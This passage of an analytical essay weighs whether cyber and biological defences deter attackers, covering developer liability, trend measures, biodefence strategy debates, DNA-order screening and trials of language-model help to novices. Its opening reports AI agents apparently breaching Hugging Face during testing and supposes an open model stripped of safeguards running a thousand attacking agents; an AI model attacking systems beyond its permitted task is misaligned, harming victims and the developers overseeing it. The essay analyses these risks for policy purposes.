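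The developer does have money and a reputation to lose, and OpenAI was also easy to identify. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and by 20 July OpenAI had concluded that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Few police investigations of hackers are as quick, and OpenAI's succeeded because the company kept records and checked them. Senator Josh Hawley later opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach, as Axios reported in September in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*.

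Holding the developer responsible resembles Buterin's proposal to make the owners of hacked computers liable, and it would give the company a reason to pay for the controls Hartman describes. Criminal law may be poorly suited to this because it usually requires intent to harm, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended this harm. A duty to compensate victims, or a fine for careless testing, does not require intent.

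A developer that fears being sued may be tempted not to look closely at its records. A law could reduce that temptation by requiring developers to keep records and penalising concealed incidents far more heavily than reported ones.

The approach fails when there is no known developer to hold responsible. Suppose a stranger downloads an open model, removes its safeguards and uses a thousand agents to attack the clinics. The company that published the model may be identifiable, but it cannot switch the agents off, and the stranger is as hard to trace as any other hacker. He may be able to attack a thousand times as many clinics in the same time, but arresting him would stop all thousand agents. AI agents therefore strengthen the case for finding the few people who run many of them, though arrests achieve no more than before if a thousand people each run one agent.

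### Trend lines that would settle the question

The number of successful attacks can fall because more attempts fail or because attackers make fewer attempts. Brookings' *How do we know when cyber defenses are working* explains that the main visible sign of successful defence is an absence of headlines, and that outsiders can't tell whether attackers failed or never tried. An article in Lawfare distinguishes a more defensible internet, where attacks continue but usually fail to cause widespread damage, from one where deterrence reduces the number of attacks. The table applies that distinction to measures that companies and police forces could publish every year.

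| Measure | If defences block attacks | If defences also discourage attackers | If punishment discourages attackers | If AI helps attackers more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts, including failed ones | No change | Fall | Fall | Rise |
| Share of attempts that succeed | Falls | Falls | No change | Rises |
| Charges per reported offence | No change | Rise if the police have fewer cases | Rise before attempts fall | Fall as cases pile up |
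| Average time a known flaw stays open to attack | Falls | Falls | No change | Rises |
| Criminal income per attempt | Falls | Falls | Little change, unless police close launderers | Rises |

The number of attempts is the most useful of these measures and the hardest to get. Ransomware counts mostly cover victims, so they miss the groups that tried and failed. Companies that protect thousands of customers could publish how many attacks they block, and decoy computers could supply an independent count. Both would also include programs that scan the internet at random, so the figures should separate random scans from attempts that somebody pursued.

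The available evidence suggests that defence blocks attacks more than it discourages attackers. Repairs and detection are faster and fewer victims pay, yet more groups are attacking more victims. Lohn discusses a list of 48 propositions about cyber conflict compiled by other scholars, one of which is that successful defence does not discourage attackers. Ransomware in 2025 fits that proposition. But criminals may need time to learn that attacks are no longer profitable, so the proposition would be wrong if attempts fell after income per victim had stayed low for several years.

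Researchers should separately track over time how far the AI models anyone can download lag behind the strongest ones, because this lag limits how long defenders can use a new model before attackers can. Early access can keep clinics ahead if most of them install patches within that time, but if patching takes longer, stronger models will expose clinics faster than their suppliers can protect them. Researchers could measure the lag and the patching time in days for the same set of flaws.

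The most useful data series on punishment has been interrupted. *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (Home Office, 2026) omits hacking and fraud because the City of London Police are moving to a new reporting system, though the Home Office has promised the figures later. The way victims report crimes will therefore change during the first complete year in which criminals are known to have used AI to find a zero-day. Unless the police run both systems side by side for a sample of cases, nobody will be able to tell whether a change in the charge rate came from the criminals, the detectives or the new reporting system.

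## Whether defences against biological attack can discourage it

Biological attacks are hard to deter by either denial or punishment. As Rob Wiblin pointed out to Buterin, nobody can repair human bodies the way developers repair software, and investigators may struggle to trace an outbreak to its source. A contagious disease also spreads without further action by the attacker, so one successful attack could do more harm than thousands of break-ins.

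### The argument between Parthemore, Weber and Mauroni

In 2019 Sandia National Laboratories, an American government research centre, and the Council on Strategic Risks held a workshop on making biological weapons obsolete. Parthemore and Weber (2021), two members of the Council, developed the idea in *A Deterrence by Denial Strategy for Addressing Biological Weapons*. They argued that Covid-19 had brought the necessary tools into use, even though the American government used them badly. South Korea developed a test in two weeks. One vaccine candidate reached clinical trials in just over a month and was approved about 11 months later, whereas earlier vaccines had usually taken more than ten years. They wanted the Pentagon to build on this until large attacks became "so ineffective as to be futile". They also wanted the United States to stop threatening nuclear retaliation for biological attacks,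 because they considered such threats risky and less likely to work than denial.

Mauroni (2021), in *Addressing Biocrises After COVID-19*, replied two weeks later that such a strategy "will not work". Mauroni, who directed the US Air Force's centre for deterrence studies, wrote that "early warning" meant 24 to 48 hours after a release, when many people would already have been exposed. There were few approved vaccines against the most likely weapons, and hundreds of American cities had no protection. Deterrence also depends on what the attacker believes, so the defender has to convince him that his attack would fail. Mauroni saw vaccines and disease surveillance as ways to reduce casualties, and wanted the United States to keep relying mainly on the threat of punishment.

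Mauroni sets a higher standard than deterrence needs, since an attack can stop being worthwhile even if some attempts would still succeed. His standard is closer to right for attackers who cannot be deterred, because the defence has to stop them every time. His point about late warning is strongest for a disease that does not spread between people, because everyone it will harm has already been exposed by the time the warning comes. With a contagious disease, the harm depends mostly on what happens in the following weeks.

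### Thirty days and sixty days

Suppose daily new infections double every three days. A delay of 48 hours would then multiply them by only about 1.6, while a delay of 30 days would multiply them by about 1,000 and a delay of 60 days by about a million. Mauroni's 48 hours would therefore be a very good result if defenders could achieve it everywhere.

Suppose also that each infected person infects 2.5 others on average. If infections double every three days, each round of infection takes about four days. If defences block 60% of transmission, each infected person infects one other on average and the outbreak stops growing. If they block more, it dies out. The table shows how the number of new infections a day changes at different levels of protection, if nothing else slows the disease.

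| Transmission blocked | People each case infects | Daily infections after 30 days, compared with the start | After 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | About 1,000 times | About 1 million times |
| 30% | 1.75 | About 70 times | About 4,800 times |
| 50% | 1.25 | About 5 times | About 30 times |
| 60% | 1 | The same | The same |
| 70% | 0.75 | 11% | 1% |

If 70% of transmission is blocked, an attack that directly infects ten people leads to about 40 infections in all. An attacker who wants mass deaths gains almost nothing from such an attack. Blocking less than 60% of transmission also helps a great deal, since blocking half reduces a millionfold increase in infections to a thirtyfold one.

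The same calculation can be applied to official targets. Nabi (2026) reports in *Biodefense Blind Spot* that the American biodefence strategy of 2022 aims for tests within 30 days of an outbreak, existing drugs adapted within 90 and vaccines within 100. If infections kept doubling every three days, they would grow more than ten-billion-fold in 100 days. The world has only eight billion people, so the disease would have run its course before the first dose. If other measures blocked half of transmission from the beginning, daily infections would grow about 280-fold in that time, and a vaccine could still protect nearly everyone. In a real outbreak, people would stay at home once they heard of the danger, which would slow growth even without official measures, but a fast vaccine still depends on something else slowing the disease first.

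### Defences that are always on

Clean indoor air, which Buterin also favours, protects people before anybody knows about an outbreak. Protective masks require a warning, but the people wearing them do not need to know which disease they face. Tests and vaccines require both a warning and a sample of the pathogen.

| Defence | When it starts to help | Must defenders know the disease? | Main limit |
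|---|---|---|---|
| Screening of DNA orders | Before an attack | Partly, because screening looks for known dangers | Most suppliers screen voluntarily |
| Clean indoor air | At once | No | Covers only the buildings that have it |
| Protective masks | When people hear a warning | No | People need masks in advance and have to wear them |
| Disease monitoring | When a signal reaches a laboratory | Partly, because much of it looks for variants of known diseases | Prevents nothing unless somebody acts on it |
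| Tests | Two weeks to a month after identification | Yes | Manufacturers have to make enough |
| Vaccines | 100 days at best | Yes | Trials, manufacture and public trust |

Nabi's main complaint is that American planners treat natural and deliberate outbreaks as one problem. Monitoring and vaccines prepared for natural diseases may fail against a disease designed to evade them. This is a good argument for defences that do not depend on the particular disease. It is a weaker argument against preparing for natural pandemics, because clean air and masks work against both natural and deliberate outbreaks.

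Clean air is less effective if people also infect one another at home. If 30% of infections happen there, cleaning the air in every other building would have to block more than 86% of transmission in those buildings to stop the outbreak on its own. Combining measures is easier. If clean air blocks 40% of transmission and masks block 40% of what remains, together they block 64%, which is just enough. These percentages are illustrative, and the real ones would vary with the disease and with how many people wore masks properly.

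Unlike the other defences, screening keeps the means of attack scarce. Companies that make DNA to order can check the sequence and the customer before they ship. But Nabi describes screening as voluntary and fragmented. The members of the main industry group have 80% of world capacity, no outside body verifies what they do, and companies have no system for telling one another about suspicious orders. Only researchers with American federal funding have to use a supplier that screens.

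In October 2025 researchers showed that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that several screening programs missed them. Updated programs caught 97% of the redesigned versions. Getting more suppliers to screen matters more than improving accuracy further, because a customer refused by one supplier can try another. A legal duty to screen, with shared records of refusals, would do more to prevent this. AI companies have begun to support such a requirement, and in June 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and others signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening and record-keeping. Screening also makes punishment a little easier, because the police can question whoever placed a refused order.

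### What exists and what it costs

In fiscal year 2024 the United States allocated about $20 billion to pandemic preparedness, by Nabi's account, and its disease control agency has spent more than $500 million on sequencing pathogens' genes. Operation Warp Speed, which sped up the Covid-19 vaccines, cost $18 billion. The federal centre that tests AI models for biological risks faced a proposed 35% budget cut for 2026. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University have asked for at least $8–10 million a year for this testing, about a two-thousandth of the preparedness budget.

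Defences that run all the time are easier to justify if they also work against natural diseases. Covid-19 cost the world about $13.8 trillion in lost output. If the chance of another pandemic as costly is 2% a year, the average loss is $276 billion a year. A defence that reduced this loss by a tenth would be worth about $28 billion a year to the world, before counting deaths. But the owner of an office block would pay for its air filters, while most of the benefit would go to people who never enter the building.

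*Biosecurity 2026* (Buchanan, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop held in March 2026 by the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory. Participants thought that most of the technologies for a strong defence against biological attack now exist but that nobody has joined them into a system. The paper also describes the US government moving away from such a system. It had stood down several biosecurity institutions, including the White House coordinating office, and had left the World Health Organization, while public trust in health agencies was falling.

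Much of the denial strategy has not been put into practice. In August 2026 Sherwood-Randall and colleagues were still recommending that Congress create the strategy's central parts. They want legal targets for how quickly a national monitoring system detects a disease, and a trust fund that releases emergency money automatically. They also propose a reserve of private laboratories and factories that the government could call on in a crisis, modelled on the arrangement under which US airlines lend their aircraft to the military.

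The National Defense University's *A Framework for Biological Weapons Deterrence* (2026) describes a similar gap, saying the United States "lacks a holistic BW [biological weapons] deterrence strategy". The framework draws on two workshops from early 2025 and was written for the defence agency that works against weapons of mass destruction. It says the government has not fully carried out or communicated a strategy for present or emerging threats, and that the Department of Defense could not do so alone. Parthemore and Weber had asked for a declared strategy more than four years earlier. Tune says the framework's launch prepared the ground for an update of the Pentagon's Biodefense Posture Review, so a declaration may follow.

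### How many people could attack

The effect of these defences also depends on how many people could attack. By Bostrom's rough figure of one person in a million, about 8,000 people worldwide would be willing to. If one person in 1,000 had the skill, and skill were unrelated to willingness, about eight people would have both. If AI gave one person in ten the skill, about 800 would.

The people most able to build biological weapons have probably been the least inclined to use them, and Sherwood-Randall and colleagues note that this has historically helped defenders. Participants in the workshop summarised by Buchanan and colleagues thought the same was true of terrorists. Groups with political aims want dramatic attacks that the public can see and attribute to them, so disease is a poor choice. Apocalyptic groups might want to use disease, but they are few and small, and the participants thought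 that a usable weapon would remain too difficult for them to build even with AI. This was the judgement of specialists, and the workshop summary offers no measurements to support it.

The best measurement of how much language models help novices with laboratory work comes from a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete harmless tasks chosen to resemble work that could be misused. Half could use only the internet, while the others could also use the leading language models of the time with the safety filters switched off. Four people with the models (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five without them (6.6%), a difference too small to show that the models helped or hindered.

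People who used the models got further through the intermediate steps and did better on four of the five tasks, so the trial does not show that the models were useless. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that a model made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. But they made this calculation after seeing the results, and the range includes no effect. If the models had doubled the odds of completing the main sequence, a trial of this size would have detected it only about a third of the time.

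The models helped less than expected. The trial's designers had planned for success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them, and a panel of experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Participants rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling equipment is easier to learn by watching. Those who used the models most did no better than the rest.

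Results look very different for biology tasks done on a computer, without a laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), people with limited training in biology performed at or above expert level on such tasks with the help of language models. Results on planning are somewhere in between. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes an earlier RAND experiment with 45 people, in which teams with a language model did not write significantly better attack plans than teams with the internet alone.

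The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a panel now based at the Atlantic Council, says in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the evidence on planning had changed by July 2026. It says controlled trials found that people with a modest scientific background produced significantly stronger plans with a leading model. The report's endnotes don't identify these trials, so readers cannot check how large the effect was or which models the researchers used. The claim is plausible, because models have improved a great deal since the RAND experiment. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues cite an April 2026 test in which an OpenAI model beat every human expert who took the same practical virology exam. But Hong and colleagues' trial gives reason not to assume that a better plan leads to a successful experiment.

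The trial is also out of date, since it used models from mid-2025 and nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models. Hong and colleagues say their result should not be used as a worst-case estimate. They also left out the work of setting up a laboratory and obtaining materials, which would make a real attempt harder than the trial.

The effect of a modest improvement in attackers' chances of success depends on how many people try. Suppose each attempt has one chance in 1,000 of success. With ten people trying, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1%, and multiplying each person's chance by 1.4 raises it to 1.4%. With 1,000 people trying, the same improvement raises it from 63% to 75%. If Buchanan and colleagues' participants are right that very few people would try, say ten, even a 2.6-fold improvement raises the risk only to 2.6%, though that is still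 high if the result could be a pandemic.

Forecasters treat novices as only part of the danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 after seeing the trial. They thought this risk would double if a future trial found a fivefold improvement in novices' success. If the risk from novices rises in proportion to their success, this implies that novices account for about a quarter of the total risk now, and trained people and governments account for the rest.

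In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median estimate from 46 experts was a 0.3% yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. This rose to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Over ten years, these risks amount to 3% and 14%. The estimates are opinions about something that has never happened, so they are better as a guide to what worries experts than as measurements.

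### Whether the attacker would know

A defence can discourage only attackers who know about it. Parthemore and Weber cite Able Response, a series of exercises that the United States and South Korea held from 2011 to 2015, which they say was partly meant to make North Korea's leaders doubt that a biological attack was worth launching. Mauroni says the exercises were a programme to improve South Korea's health surveillance and had nothing to do with denial. Neither offers evidence of what North Korea's leaders thought, which would be needed to tell whether the exercises discouraged an attack.

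A lone attacker is even less likely to notice a military exercise or read a posture review. Hijackers learned from the news whether other hijackers had failed, but biological attacks are so rare that a lone attacker has almost no failures to learn from.

Some defences are easier to publicise than others. A government can tell everyone which buildings have filtered air, because knowing about a filter does not help an attacker get past it, although the attacker could choose another building. A map of the monitoring network would show an attacker which places are not monitored, but officials could keep the locations secret and publish how quickly the network detects ordinary diseases.

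Even if defences were excellent and well known, it would be hard to tell whether they had discouraged anyone. Buchanan and colleagues' participants found "no good explanation" for the near absence of biological attacks. Technical barriers seemed low to them, and deterrence seemed weak. They suspected that the taboo against such weapons is stronger than most people assume, or that explosives look more promising to attackers. If people hold back for those reasons, it would be a mistake to credit defences for the lack of attacks, and defences would be needed most if the taboo weakened.

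### Attackers who want fear

In 2001 somebody sent contaminated letters through the American post. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues count five deaths, 17 other infections and billions of dollars in clean-up costs. The disease did not spread from person to person, so a defence against epidemics would have made little difference. An attacker who wanted to frighten the country would have regarded the attack as a success.

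Suppose such an attacker spends 20 on an attempt. It has a 3% chance of causing a large outbreak, which is worth 1,000 to him, and a 10% chance of causing a small incident that terrifies a city, which is worth 300. Each possibility is worth 30 to him on average, so he expects to gain 40 after subtracting the 20 he spends. If clean air, masks and vaccines make a large outbreak impossible, he still expects to gain 10, so the defence doesn't discourage him.

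To discourage him as well, the defender has to reduce the fear's value to him by more than a third. Quick tests that show people whether they are infected help, as do a fast clean-up and officials whom the public believes. The loss of public trust that Buchanan and colleagues report therefore weakens deterrence as well as treatment. A 20% risk of losing 50 through punishment would also cancel the remaining gain.

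### Three things to test

Counting attacks will not show whether biological defences deter them. If attacks happened once every ten years on average and a new defence halved that rate, researchers would need about 200 years of records to be reasonably sure of the change, even if they knew the original rate exactly. They can separately test each step of the argument that defences deter attacks, and do so much sooner.

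One open question is whether always-on defences, such as cleaner indoor air, block enough transmission. A government could choose towns at random, clean the air in their schools, offices and public transport, and compare how fast ordinary winter infections spread there and in other towns. The trial would have to cover whole towns because people carry infections between buildings. If cleaner air cut transmission by 10%, the argument for denial would rest mainly on masks and vaccines. If it cut transmission by half, a vaccine developed in a hundred days would become a serious defence. The result would apply only roughly to a new disease that spreads differently.

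Officials can test warning and screening with drills. They could add coded, harmless samples to the material that monitoring laboratories receive and count the days until someone reports them. They could also place harmless test orders with DNA suppliers to see how many the suppliers stop. Unannounced drills would be more informative than planned exercises. Each three days saved in detection halves the outbreak responders face, so officials could also use the results to judge whether money is better spent on faster warning or faster vaccines.

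Researchers should repeat Hong and colleagues' trial with current models and more people. They would need more than 600 participants, about four times as many as last time, to reliably detect a doubling of the 6.6% success rate. A large effect would mean that the number of possible attackers is growing faster than the workshop participants assumed, and that defenders should rely less on discouraging attackers and more on blocking them.

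Attackers' belief in the defences is the hardest thing to test, because few attackers are available to ask. Court records, seized documents and interviews with people who considered a biological attack and dropped the idea could show why. If they cite disgust, difficulty or fear of infecting their own families, but never vaccines or monitoring, then biological defences save lives without deterring attacks. If several gave up because they expected the outbreak to be stopped, that would be the evidence Parthemore and Weber's argument has so far lacked.
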